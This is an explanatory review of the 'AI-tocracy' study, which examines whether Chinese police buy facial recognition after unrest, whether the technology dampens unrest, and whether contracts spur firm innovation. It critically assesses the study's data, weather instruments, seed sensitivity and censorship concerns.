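# The "AI-tocracy" study of facial recognition, unrest and innovation in China

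## The question and the data

An AI-tocracy is a stable arrangement in which artificial intelligence helps an autocratic government stay in power and that government's purchases sustain AI innovation. In their economics paper *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this arrangement in China's market for facial recognition, software that matches a face on camera to a known person. They make three claims. First, local police and security offices buy more facial recognition after protests or other political unrest. Second, places that have bought more of it then see less unrest in conditions that would normally provoke it. Third, the firms that win the contracts then release more software, for commercial customers as well as for the state.

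### Why autocracy and AI might fit together

Political economists had long expected autocracy and invention to hinder each other. Rulers who profit from the existing order have reason to fear new technology, because growth erodes their income and political position. Inventors also have reason to hold back, because nothing stops the state from seizing a successful company. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, add that censorship also hinders invention, because scientists do less original work when they cannot exchange information freely or choose their own research questions.

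Some autocracies have led in science and technology. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into space, and imperial Germany was a leader in chemical engineering. Beraja and colleagues interpret these as cases of a regime funding science that strengthened it, and they argue that AI fits this pattern for two reasons.

"AI-tocracy" gives two reasons why autocracy and AI innovation might reinforce each other. First, AI is a technology of prediction, and an autocrat has many uses for predictions about people. Software can identify and track individuals, pick out likely protesters, and help officials target rewards and punishments at particular people. Second, a firm that builds a face-matching system for the police may gain access to large government datasets. It can reuse the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops or phone makers, a channel that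 three of the four authors had examined in an earlier paper on government data. Contracts also bring in money, which helps firms cover the fixed costs of research.

The loop is not inevitable. Police work might pull a firm's engineers away from commercial products, or the winning firms might take staff and customers from their rivals, leaving the industry no more inventive overall. Even if each step works, a stable AI-tocracy results only if the gains outweigh the old drawbacks of autocracy. Karpa and colleagues did not settle whether they would, because in their view that depends on what AI research needs next. A need for large datasets would favour China, while a need for fundamentally new ideas would favour the United States. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

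The study's wording became more cautious during 2021. In an August conference draft, *AI-tocracy: the Symbiosis of Autocrats and Innovators*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2021) wrote that their results "establish the conditions" for sustained AI innovation under the Chinese regime. In the November working paper, issued by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Beraja and colleagues (2021) wrote only that the results "suggest the possibility" of it. The final article, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published online in March 2023, kept the softer phrase and added evidence on exports and on firms that won no contracts. *Replication Data for: 'AI-tocracy'* (Yuchtman, Beraja and colleagues, 2023) contains the data and programs behind the tables.

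### How to read the estimates

Most of the analysis of unrest and purchases compares prefectures, the level of Chinese government below the province, quarter by quarter. There are 344 of them in the data. In its barest form, the comparison for the first link is:

$$\text{Purchases}_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{Unrest}_{i,t} + \gamma_i + \alpha_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *i* stands for a prefecture and *t* for a quarter. The coefficient of interest, β, measures how much purchases in the next quarter rise with unrest in this one. The last term, ε, is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

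The terms γ and α are fixed effects. The prefecture fixed effect γ removes everything that stays constant about a place. For example, a rich coastal city may always have more protests and more police money than a small inland prefecture, and without γ that permanent gap would be mistaken for an effect of protest on spending. The quarter fixed effect α removes whatever affects the whole country at once, such as a national surveillance campaign. The remaining comparison tests whether a prefecture bought more than was usual for it after a quarter with more unrest than was usual for it.

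Fixed effects do not control for causes that change within one place over time. A building boom, for example, could bring land disputes and a bigger police budget to the same prefecture in the same year. The usual remedy is an instrument, a source of variation that changes the amount of unrest and affects police purchases only through unrest. Beraja and colleagues use local weather. If purchases also follow the part of unrest that weather predicts, a building boom is a much less likely explanation. This argument depends on weather affecting purchases only through unrest, which researchers can make plausible but cannot prove from the data.

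Most of the estimates for prefectures are standardised coefficients, expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely a quantity varies. One standard deviation is about 18.5 events per prefecture and quarter for unrest, and about 3.5 contracts for public security procurement. A coefficient of 0.1 would therefore mean that 18.5 extra events go with roughly 0.35 of an extra contract. The average prefecture has only 2.4 events in a quarter, so a rise of one standard deviation in unrest would be very large for most places. The standard deviation is so high because of a small number of very high counts. The figure in brackets after an estimate is its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. By convention, researchers call an estimate statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error.

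### Unrest and contracts

The data on unrest come from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world and assign each a date, place and type. An event counts once even if several outlets cover it. Beraja and colleagues use events from 2014 to 2020, leaving out earlier years because GDELT's coverage of them is patchier. More than 100 news sources covered China during this period. After dropping a small number of national and international events, they have 9,267 events in three categories: protests, such as demonstrations and hunger strikes; demands, such as those for aid or a change of policy; and threats, which include threatened boycotts and political dissent.

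Going by the averages, about 45% of the events the study counts as unrest are threats, 30% are demands and only 25% are protests. Much of the unrest is therefore talk reported in newspapers, and some of it may never have led to a street protest.

Beraja and colleagues took 2,997,105 contracts from the procurement database of China's Ministry of Finance to measure police purchases. The contracts cover all levels of government from 2013 to 2019, and each entry gives the good or service, the date, the price and the winning bid. To find the contracts for facial recognition, they compiled a list of 7,837 Chinese firms in the field from Tianyancha, a commercial database of companies, and checked the firms' descriptions and product lists by hand. The list includes specialists such as Yitu, hardware makers such as Hikvision, and the AI units of conglomerates such as Baidu. They then kept the contracts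 that these firms won.

On 29 August 2018, for example, a municipal police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang signed one of those contracts with an AI firm to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". The system had to cover at least 30 million people.

Other contracts may be less clear. "AI-tocracy" identifies AI contracts by their seller, so an order for ordinary equipment from a firm on the list could count as a purchase of AI. The range of buyers is also broad. Public security contracts include those with police departments, border control and national security units, and the offices responsible for domestic security and "stability maintenance", as well as those under national surveillance programmes such as Skynet. They also include contracts with "smart city" and digital urban management offices, which may handle routine matters such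 as traffic.

This procedure yields 28,023 public security contracts, held by 1,095 firms, or 14% of the firms on the list. These firms have an average of almost 26 contracts each. Contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, serve as a comparison group. The main analysis leaves out purchases by central and provincial authorities because there is no way to link them to unrest in a particular prefecture. This exclusion matters most in Xinjiang, which is under especially heavy surveillance and where the provincial government signed almost 40% of the public security AI contracts.

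Two totals in the article's text do not match its summary table. The text gives 9,267 unrest events and 6,557 non–public security contracts, but multiplying the table's averages by 8,167 observations gives about 19,800 and 18,700. Beraja and colleagues do not explain the gaps, which also appear in the August 2021 draft.

Two smaller datasets cover police camera purchases and hiring. Beraja and colleagues found 17,306 contracts for high-resolution surveillance cameras, which supply the images for facial-recognition systems. The average prefecture bought 60,437 cameras between 2013 and 2019, and the median prefecture bought about a third as many. A private recruitment-services company supplied listings of police vacancies, and the researchers sorted these into street jobs and desk jobs.

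### Software and exports

Beraja and colleagues measure innovation by counting new software. Chinese firms must register new releases and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the researchers collected every such record for the firms on their list. As a check, they compared the records with the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company. All 103 releases in the prospectus were in their data. They also found that firms with more registered software have higher market values, so the count tracks something investors care about. However, it gives a modest product the same weight as a breakthrough. The researchers concede that most of these products are small inventions, though they use the phrase "frontier innovation" throughout.

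The claim about commercial spillovers depends on knowing who each product was for, but the registrations do not include this information. The authors and their assistants sorted 13,000 products by hand, then used 90% of them to train a neural network, a program that learns to classify from examples, and the other 10% to test it. They sorted the products by customer into government (such as a system for monitoring traffic on main roads), commercial (such as visual recognition for shops) and general, where the description named no clear user. They also sorted them by function, to identify the products that were AI proper. The network's median accuracy was 98% on function but only 72% on customer.

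An error rate of more than a quarter is a real weakness because it affects the data behind the paper's most striking result. If a firm wins a police contract and then writes only police software, but the network labels some of it commercial, the firm will appear to have branched out. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this concern by reporting that the network is very accurate on government software and tends to put doubtful commercial products in the general category, which would make the commercial count too low. A wholly spurious commercial boom is therefore unlikely, but the size of any increase remains uncertain. The average firm in the data registers 5.8 products a quarter, of which the network classes 1.7 as government and 2.4 as commercial.

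The authors use exports as a rough test of quality, reasoning that a firm that sells abroad has to match foreign competitors. They started with the bibliography of a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, which has 1,300 references on purchases by governments in 75 countries. They added deals from company press releases and news stories, and found 176 export deals across all 7,837 firms. With so few deals, a small number more or less can change the results.

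### How far to trust the unrest record

All of the study's data on unrest come from news reports, and the Chinese state controls the Chinese press. Beraja and colleagues offer three defences of the data. First, they cite work by Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu to argue that censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest. Some scholars think the central government even benefits from such reports because they expose failing local officials. Second, GDELT's totals are very close to those from other sources, such as the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. Third, protests, demands and threats differ in how sensitive they are, but analyses of each type give broadly similar results.

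The claim that censors leave local unrest alone is the weakest of these. Karpa and colleagues describe contrary research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, which found that Chinese internet censors allow a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action. Those findings concern social media, whereas GDELT relies on news, so they do not refute the defence, but they make it hard to take for granted. The match with Radio Free Asia supports GDELT's measure of the overall level of unrest. However, two sources can agree on a total while recording different events in different places, and the study depends on placing events in the right prefecture and quarter. Comparing event types would reveal censorship that is stricter on protests than on demands, but not censorship that restricts all local news alike.

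Some kinds of censorship would do limited harm to the estimates. If reporting is always thinner in one prefecture than in another, the fixed effects absorb much of the difference. Random gaps in the record mostly pull estimates towards zero, so the study would understate the effect of unrest on purchases. Censorship that changes over time in step with police spending is a more serious problem. If a local government responds to trouble by buying facial recognition and also pressing local editors not to report unrest, recorded unrest would fall whether or not fewer people protested. This matters most for the claim that the technology suppresses unrest.

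Zhang and Pan's *CASM* provides a richer record of Chinese protest. They trained neural networks on the text and images of social media posts to find those about offline collective action, and identified more than 100,000 events in China from 2010 to 2017, or over 12,000 a year. GDELT's 9,267 events average about 1,300 a year, and only about a quarter of those are protests. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the definitions differ and social media is censored too, but it suggests that GDELT records a small fraction of protests. Checking whether the two records identify the same prefectures and quarters as restive from 2014 to 2017, when they overlap, would test the unrest measure better than comparing totals, but Beraja and colleagues name only Radio Free Asia as an outside source for their comparison.

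## Prefecture records: unrest and police purchases

The first claim, that police buy more facial recognition after unrest, depends on a fuller version of the prefecture comparison. Beraja and colleagues estimated this equation:

$$\text{AI}_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{Unrest}_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The left side is public security purchases by prefecture *i* in the quarter after *t*. The one-quarter lag gives officials time to draw up and sign a contract. The terms β, α and γ are the same as before.

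The added term is δX, where X is a characteristic of the prefecture, such as its GDP. δ can take a different value in every quarter, so richer prefectures can follow a different path from poorer ones. For instance, if a national programme led rich cities in particular to buy more AI in 2017, δ would account for the difference. The researchers treated population and local government revenue in the same way. In some versions they also controlled for the AI stock, the public security contracts a prefecture had accumulated before the unrest.

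### The ordinary estimate

With the GDP control, β is 0.199 (0.043). It ranges from 0.196 to 0.205 with other sets of controls, so differences in wealth, size or budget do not seem to explain it.

Beraja and colleagues describe the outcome as purchases per head in their text, but as the number of contracts in the notes to their results. If it is the number of contracts, 18.5 more unrest events in a quarter are associated with about 0.7 more contracts in the next, or one for every 27 events. At that rate, an average prefecture, which has 2.4 events a quarter, would sign one extra contract only if unrest rose to about twelve times its usual level. Even if the whole association is causal, average unrest explains only about 5% of purchases, or 0.09 of the 1.7 contracts that a prefecture signs in an average quarter. The true share may be higher, because news reports miss many protests, but most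 police purchases of facial recognition probably have other causes.

The estimate may also depend heavily on a few places, because a linear regression gives great weight to quarters with very high counts of unrest. If most of those quarters come from a handful of big cities, β mainly reflects how police in those cities behave and is a poor guide to a small inland prefecture. The main results use raw event counts. Repeating the analysis with logged counts, or without the largest cities, would show how far the pattern holds elsewhere.

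The result seems to hold at least for street protests. In a March 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues gave separate estimates for each type of unrest. The estimate for protests was about six times its standard error, compared with 2.7 times for threats and 1.9 times for demands. That is reassuring because threats and demands make up most of the recorded events.

To check whether restive prefectures were already buying more AI before the unrest, the researchers estimated purchases from two quarters before it to three quarters after. Because unrest often carries over from one quarter to the next, they put all these quarters into one regression to separate their effects. Purchases were slightly higher just before unrest, rose much more in the quarter after it, and then fell back, which a steady upward trend would not produce.

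A sudden local change could still make police purchases follow unrest without the unrest causing them. A building boom, for instance, might lead to demolitions that provoke protests at once, and to a bigger police budget whose contracts take another quarter to sign.

The March 2022 draft includes a placebo test, which repeats the analysis for schools, hospitals and state banks, where no effect of unrest should appear. A general local enthusiasm for technology should increase these buyers' purchases of facial recognition as well as those of the police. The estimate for these buyers was 0.034 (0.018), against 0.971 (0.337) for the police, both in contracts per million residents. The increase after unrest was therefore largely confined to the police. The test cannot rule out a building boom that enlarged only the police budget.

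### Building an instrument from weather

Beraja and colleagues used weather as an instrument for unrest to deal with hidden causes such as a building boom. Extreme weather causes hardship, and people may blame officials for a poor response. Bad weather also makes it harder for people to gather in the street and for the police to deploy. These effects can work in opposite directions, so the researchers had no obvious single measure of weather to use. Choosing one by hand would also have let them try many and keep whichever gave the best result.

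They therefore started with all 18 variables that Chinese weather stations consistently record, including temperature, rain, hail, thunder, wind, air pressure and visibility. They assigned each prefecture the daily readings from its nearest station. They then multiplied together each of the 153 possible pairs of variables, because thunder combined with poor visibility, for example, may have an effect that neither has alone.

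Next, they added an indicator of whether unrest occurred in at least one other prefecture on the same day. Local weather may determine whether people protest when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but on most days it makes no difference because nobody is planning to protest. Combining the indicator with each weather variable and each pair of variables brings the list to more than 300 candidate predictors.

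To choose among them, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients. In outline, it chooses the coefficients *b* to minimise:

$$\sum_{i,d}\Big(\text{Unrest}_{id} - \sum_j b_j W_{j,id}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

Here *d* is a day and each *W* is a candidate predictor. The first part is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty, set by λ, for every nonzero coefficient. A predictor that reduces the error by less than its penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero and drops out. The three leading predictors that remained were thunder combined with unrest elsewhere, thunder combined with visibility, and a combination of rainfall, air pressure and unrest elsewhere.

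The researchers added up the daily predictions by quarter to match the pace of police purchasing. This also reduces the effect of storms that only postpone a protest by a few days. To keep LASSO from fitting accidental patterns, they used cross-fitting, which splits the data at random into groups, chooses predictors in some groups and applies them to the others. The second stage relates purchases to the part of unrest that the weather terms predict.

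### The instrumented results and the random seed

The instrumented estimate is 0.377 (0.084), nearly double the ordinary one. It falls to about 0.35 (0.08) when the researchers control for the AI stock.

They also tried several variations. One used only rain, thunder and wind, and another counted unrest elsewhere within a week instead of on the same day. Two more used LIML and JIVE, estimators that are less prone to bias when instruments are weak or numerous. All the results were positive, statistically significant and between about 0.20 and 0.40. These checks make it less likely that the finding comes from one choice of method. However, every version relies on weather combined with unrest elsewhere, so if that combination is a bad instrument, the problem affects them all.

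Beraja and colleagues offer two reasons why the instrumented estimate might be larger than the ordinary one. Errors in the unrest data may pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. The instrumented estimate may also mostly reflect prefectures that own little AI, where weather has more influence on unrest and police may have more reason to buy it.

A footnote in the article suggests a less interesting reason. The random split depends on a "seed", the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and all the main results use seed 1. The researchers also ran the first 100 seeds, and the median estimate was 0.241. This is much closer to the ordinary estimate:

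| Estimate | Standardised coefficient | Unrest events per extra contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 27 |
| Instrumented, seed 1 | 0.377 | 14 |
| Instrumented, median of 100 seeds | 0.241 | 22 |

Seed 1 is a natural default, and nothing suggests that the researchers picked it for its result. Still, the median estimate, 0.241, summarizes the method's results better. It differs from the ordinary estimate by only about a quarter as much as the published estimate does, which leaves little difference for the two explanations to account for. An estimate that changes this much with a random split may also depend on a few unusual observations, as one might expect with such skewed data.

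In the March 2022 draft, the gap ran the other way, with an instrumented estimate of 0.743 (0.325), below the ordinary estimate of 0.971. Beraja and colleagues started from 30 weather variables in that draft, and LASSO selected mostly combinations of hail, thunder and strong gusts. The safest reading is that the two methods roughly agree and that neither the size nor the direction of the gap means much.

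### Does weather affect purchases only through unrest?

The exclusion assumption requires that weather influence police purchases only through unrest, which is hard to guarantee because weather affects so many things. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, discusses an article in which the political scientist Jonathan Mellon counted 137 potential violations for studies that use weather as an instrument. In the Chinese case, a storm might alter police purchases even without any protests, by damaging police cameras, changing the crime rate or cutting the tax revenue that pays for equipment.

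Beraja and colleagues have a fairly good answer to the concern that weather might affect police purchases other than through unrest. Controlling for local GDP and government revenue leaves the estimate at 0.377, so money is an unlikely route. They also ran the same LASSO procedure on weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, and no weather variable predicted police purchases. If storms led to purchases by wrecking cameras, they should do so whether or not people were protesting in another province. LASSO discards weak predictors by design, so the test is not conclusive, but it makes most ordinary side effects of weather less worrying.

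The same exercise also exposed a weakness, since weather alone does not strongly predict unrest either. The instrument works because weather is interacted with unrest elsewhere, which, unlike weather, is a political event. It is also unclear why the interaction works. In the March 2022 draft, the researchers called the predicted part "fine weather", yet the combination of hail and thunder was associated with more unrest. The final article uses the more neutral "conducive weather". LASSO selects whatever predicts well, with or without a sensible mechanism, and the exclusion assumption is harder to judge when the mechanism is unknown.

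The interaction also creates a risk of spurious correlation, which Christian and Barrett (2022) explain in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* using research on the causes of war. One well-known study used American wheat harvests as an instrument for food aid and concluded that the aid increased conflict. Its data cover 36 years, but harvests and wars both change slowly, so those years may contain only one or two long swings rather than 36 independent observations. A long swing in harvests can easily coincide with one in wars by chance.

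Researchers often try to solve this by multiplying the slow national or global series by a local characteristic and adding fixed effects for each period. Christian and Barrett show that this does not always work. Applied to China, suppose that the instrument were simply *w*, how thundery a prefecture is, times *Z*, how common unrest is across the country in a quarter. Suppose also that a national build-up of surveillance proceeds at pace τ, and that each prefecture joins it with strength ψ. In a simplified form of their model, the instrumented estimate is then:

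$$\hat\beta_{IV} = \frac{\beta\chi + B}{\chi + \alpha B}, \qquad B \propto \operatorname{cov}(\psi_i, w_i)\times \operatorname{cov}(\tau_t, Z_t)$$

In this formula χ is how strongly the instrument affects unrest, and α is any effect of purchases on unrest. If B is zero, the estimate equals the true effect β. But B differs from zero if prefectures with more thunder took part in the build-up more than others and the build-up happened to move with national unrest. The estimate would then differ from zero even if unrest had no effect on purchases. Christian and Barrett (2024) kept this warning in the version that the Economic Journal published.

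This objection has some force for "AI-tocracy". The data cover only about 24 quarters, and police AI contracts grew steadily through the period. If thundery southern prefectures expanded their surveillance faster than dry northern ones, and unrest across China happened to follow a similar path, the instrument's estimate could reflect that coincidence. The controls for GDP, population and revenue would correct for this only to the extent that those factors explain the faster expansion.

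The Chinese data are less vulnerable than the wheat data to slow trends that happen to line up. Storms vary from day to day and place to place, so the instrument contains many separate shocks rather than one national series. Local unrest is also much less persistent than the wheat instrument. Its correlation from one quarter to the next is 0.30, while the wheat instrument's correlation from one year to the next is above 0.9. In the March 2022 draft, weather-driven unrest did not significantly predict police purchases in earlier quarters, which it probably would have done if two slow trends had lined up by chance. It also did not increase purchases by schools, hospitals and banks; the estimate was −0.102 (0.067). The draft used an earlier version of the instrument, so these two checks support the final one only indirectly.

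Neighbouring prefectures also pose a problem because they have similar weather. The 344 prefectures draw on only 260 weather stations, so some have identical readings. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) simulates cases where rainfall and the outcome both follow regional patterns. Standard tests found an effect that did not exist in up to 99% of cases, and fixed effects did not remove the problem when regions had different trends over time. A storm in one prefecture may also affect unrest in the next, and police may buy equipment in response to unrest in a neighbouring prefecture.

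The published standard errors allow for correlation between quarters within a prefecture, but not between neighbouring prefectures. The March 2022 draft allowed for correlation within the same province and year, and its instrumented estimate was 2.3 times its standard error, compared with 4.5 times in the final article. The outcome and the instrument also changed between versions, so the comparison is rough, but the published standard errors may be too small.

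*Spurious Weather Effects* re-examined a Norwegian study of rain and voter turnout by using rainfall on days without an election. A similar test for China would combine each prefecture's weather with unrest elsewhere on the wrong dates. If this false instrument also predicted police purchases, the real one would lose most of its value. Without such a test, the weather results make a causal effect more plausible but do not prove it. The rise in police purchases in the quarter after unrest is still the stronger evidence.

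### Cameras and police jobs

Officials might buy facial recognition software after a protest only to show their superiors that they had acted. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the police meant to use it. The software needs images, so police who meant to use it should also buy high-resolution cameras.

Police bought more cameras in the quarter after unrest. The ordinary estimates are 0.42 to 0.44 (0.08), and the instrumented ones are 0.56 to 0.60 (about 0.17). The ordinary estimates imply about 5,400 more cameras for 18.5 more events, or nearly 300 per event. That is a large increase, since the average prefecture buys 2,118 cameras a quarter. However, camera purchases are very uneven, so a few huge orders may account for much of it. Where contracts did not give the number of cameras, the researchers estimated it from the price. Cameras are also highly visible, so an official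 who only wanted to impress superiors might well buy them too.

Changes in police hiring are harder to explain if the AI purchases were only for show. In the March 2022 draft, Beraja and colleagues found that a prefecture with one standard deviation more public security AI contracts hired fewer police a year later, by 0.072 standard deviations (0.039), or about six officers against an average of 59 hires a year. The share of desk jobs among the new hires rose by 4.7 percentage points (2.0). This is consistent with police needing fewer officers on patrol and more people to analyze the software's output.

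The fall in hiring is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. A police department that has just spent heavily on equipment may also have less money for salaries. The statistical evidence for the shift towards desk jobs is stronger, and a tight budget would not obviously cause that shift.

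## Weather shocks: whether facial recognition reduces unrest

The study's second claim is that facial recognition reduces unrest, which is harder to test than whether police buy it. Police could buy the technology after every protest and still gain nothing from it. Beraja and colleagues suggest that, besides helping officers identify and track people, it might deter others from joining a protest.

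### Why a before-and-after comparison would mislead

Comparing unrest before and after police sign a contract would overstate the software's effect, because police tend to buy after a quarter of unusually high unrest, and most such quarters are followed by more normal ones whatever the police do. The correlation between unrest in one quarter and the next is only 0.30, so 20 extra events in one quarter would predict about six in the next, even if the police bought nothing. The comparison would wrongly attribute the drop of 14 to the software.

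Comparing heavy buyers with light buyers would mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the software's effect. Police buy most where they expect unrest, so heavy buyers would probably have more of it even if the software worked well.

Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how prefectures respond to shocks that the police cannot control. When conditions favour unrest, does less of it occur where the police already own more AI? They measured those conditions by conducive weather, the amount of unrest that their model predicts from local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China. Their equation is:

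$$\text{Unrest}_{it} = \beta_1\,\text{AIstock}_{i,t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Weather}_{it} + \beta_3\,(\text{Weather}_{it}\times\text{AIstock}_{i,t-1}) + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \delta_t X_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

The AI stock covers contracts signed up to the previous quarter, so unrest in the current quarter cannot have affected it. The fixed effects and controls are the same as in the analysis of purchases. One extra standard deviation of conducive weather changes unrest by β₂ + β₃ × AI stock. Because the stock is standardised, β₂ is the effect of weather in a prefecture with an average stock, and β₃ is the change in that effect for each extra standard deviation of stock. If facial recognition helps police contain unrest, β₃ should be negative.

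### The main estimate

With the GDP control, β₂ is 0.918 (0.161) and β₃ is −0.227 (0.115). In a prefecture with an average AI stock, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest is associated with about 17 more unrest events. If the stock is one standard deviation above average, the effect of weather falls to 0.691, or about 13 events. The extra AI is associated with a 25% smaller increase in unrest.

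A conventional 95% confidence interval around that 25% runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The interaction is significant at the 5% level when the researchers control for population or include all the controls together, but only at the 10% level when they control for GDP or government revenue alone. This difference matters little, because all four estimates are about two standard errors from zero. Estimates this close to the threshold could easily lose significance with a different random seed, given how much the seed changed the instrumented estimate for police purchases.

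The article illustrates the result with a graph comparing prefectures two standard deviations above and below the average AI stock. Unrest responds to weather almost three times as strongly in the low-stock case. But the low-stock line may not describe any real prefecture, because a prefecture cannot have a negative number of contracts. For new contracts in a quarter, zero is only half a standard deviation below the average, and the accumulated stock may be similarly skewed. The 25% figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect.

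Facial recognition could weaken the effect of weather on unrest without reducing unrest overall. Because the weather measure averages zero, β₁ gives the average association between AI stock and unrest across all prefectures and quarters. It is −0.008 (0.004), which is about 0.15 fewer events a quarter, or 6% of the average of 2.4. With all the controls it shrinks to −0.002 (0.005), which is indistinguishable from zero. In this model, higher unrest in unfavourable weather almost cancels out lower unrest in conducive weather, though Beraja and colleagues note that the increase is not statistically significant. β₁ could understate a real reduction, since restive prefectures buy more AI in the first place. Even so, the estimates give little direct evidence that facial recognition has lowered total unrest.

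### AI combined with cameras

If facial recognition suppresses unrest, it should work better where police have many cameras. The researchers tested this by replacing the AI stock with the product of the AI stock and the camera stock. With this change, the weather coefficient is 0.911 (0.159) and the interaction coefficient is −0.569 (0.228). These estimates imply a 62% reduction in the effect of weather, though the researchers describe it as cutting the effect in half.

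Beraja and colleagues conclude that cameras amplify the effect of AI. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two percentages. The two interaction estimates differ by only about 1.3 standard errors if they are independent, and a standard deviation of the combined stock is a different amount of equipment from a standard deviation of AI. The equation also leaves out the separate AI and camera stocks, so it cannot isolate what the combination adds.

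The combined stock has a positive coefficient of its own, 0.246 (0.107). The full association between the combined stock and unrest is therefore:

$$0.246 - 0.569\times\text{Weather}$$

The association between the combined stock of cameras and software and unrest is negative only when weather conducive to unrest is more than 0.43 standard deviations above average. In average weather, a one-standard-deviation increase in the stock is associated with 4.6 more unrest events. Cameras and software are unlikely to cause protests, so police in restive places probably buy more of both. If this selection can produce a coefficient of 0.246, it may also distort the estimated interaction between the stock and weather.

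Cameras alone do not appear to suppress unrest, which suggests that the main result does not simply reflect heavy police spending on any kind of equipment. However, errors in the estimated camera numbers could hide a real effect of cameras.

### Other differences between prefectures

The weather is plausibly random, but prefectures choose how much facial recognition to buy. If weather shocks lead to less unrest in prefectures that buy more, the technology may be the reason, or those prefectures may differ in other ways that make them less responsive to shocks.

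Beraja and colleagues considered several such differences. The table gives the estimates that they obtained with the GDP control.

| What they combined with conducive weather | Interaction (standard error) | Change in the effect of weather |
|---|---|---|
| Public security AI stock | −0.227 (0.115) | −25% |
| Public security AI stock × camera stock | −0.569 (0.228) | −62% |
| Non–public security AI stock | −0.044 (0.030) | −5% |
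| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 (0.019) | −1% |

The most informative test uses non–public security AI. Well-run, technologically ambitious local governments might both buy AI for hospitals and schools as well as the police and be better at preventing unrest. If so, AI in hospitals and schools should also appear to reduce unrest. Its estimated effect is small and not statistically significant, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

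However, the difference between a significant estimate and an insignificant one may not itself be significant. Here the difference is 0.182. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is about 0.119, so the difference is about 1.5 standard errors. With other controls, it is at most 1.7 standard errors. These figures are approximate because the estimates come from the same prefectures and so are not independent. A single regression containing both kinds of AI would test the difference properly.

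Police AI contracts grew steadily from 2013 to 2019, so observations with a large AI stock tend to come from later years. If unrest became less responsive to weather throughout China for some other reason, such as tighter control of the press, that change could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The quarter fixed effects would not remove it, because they adjust for the national level of unrest and not for its sensitivity to weather. Non–public security AI also grew steadily, so its small estimate makes this explanation less likely, but the gap between the two estimates is too imprecise to rule it out. The researchers could address the problem directly by allowing the effect of weather to vary from quarter to quarter.

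Past unrest might also matter. A prefecture with recent protests may have cracked down in ways unrelated to AI, or its residents may have become readier to protest again. The estimate for the previous quarter's unrest is close to zero, which is reassuring about short-term reactions. But police build up their stock of AI over years, and one quarter of unrest is a poor measure of a long history of repression.

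Ambitious leaders may try harder to prevent unrest by every available means, so the researchers also estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from age, time in office and rank. They found no clear sign that the response to weather depends on this chance. Controlling for past police hiring and its interaction with weather barely changed the main interaction, which was −0.272, compared with −0.266 with the standard controls.

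Police hiring covers only a small part of local surveillance, though. In ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices for surveillance equipment and services. Besides facial recognition, officials sought devices that collect data from passing phones, tools for searching smartphones, and software meant to predict crime. ChinaFile also describes "grid management", in which government workers each monitor a small neighbourhood and report anything unusual. A former mayor of Guangzhou said that a worker responsible for 200 families could account for every family member within six months.

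These workers do not appear in the police vacancy data. A prefecture that buys a lot of facial recognition may also have more neighbourhood monitors, more phone surveillance and better files on known protesters. If so, β₃ measures the combined effect of all these measures, and the software could account for anywhere from none to most of it.

### From purchases to use

The study has contracts showing that police bought facial recognition technology, but no data on its deployment. It does not record whether the cameras worked, whether anyone watched for the alerts, or how often a match led police to a protester. MIT's news article about the study, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, nevertheless says that increased "deployment" of the technology "quells dissent".

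ChinaFile warns that purchases are "far from an infallible predictor" of what officials install or how well they use it. Its reporters found a patchwork of local systems, and even the most advanced could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. Many cameras also had no built-in facial recognition. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed only five as compatible with the technology, three for the bus station and two for a temple. Facial recognition software can also use sufficiently sharp images from other cameras, so five is a minimum. ChinaFile could not report on the ground in China, so it could not determine how much of the equipment went unused.

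The notices do make the proposed mechanism more believable. Officials in several places wanted cameras that would check faces against police blacklists in real time, and a district of Hangzhou bought a system that could hold up to 999 separate lists. One city in Gansu counted people who petition the government among the "key persons" it wanted to analyse. Local authorities clearly intended to use surveillance against potential protesters. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* adds that a system need not work perfectly to be an effective means of control. People who believe a camera may recognise them might stay home even if nobody has switched on the software.

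The AI stock may also count some of the wrong purchases. ChinaFile found the phrase "human face" in about 350 notices of awarded contracts from 2018 and 470 from 2019. Beraja and colleagues counted every public security contract won by a facial-recognition firm, an average of about 4,000 a year. The two projects selected their documents differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many contracts in the AI stock were for other products.

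The stock may miss real purchases too. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a study of Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong for the research organisation C4ADS, found that police were the main buyers of surveillance equipment, including AI systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. They relied largely on domestic distributors, especially the three biggest telecommunications companies. If a police department buys facial recognition through a telecommunications company, the AI stock will miss the contract unless that company is on the researchers' list of AI firms. Random errors of both kinds would usually make the technology look less effective than it is, but errors that vary with a prefecture's wealth or politics could bias the result either way.

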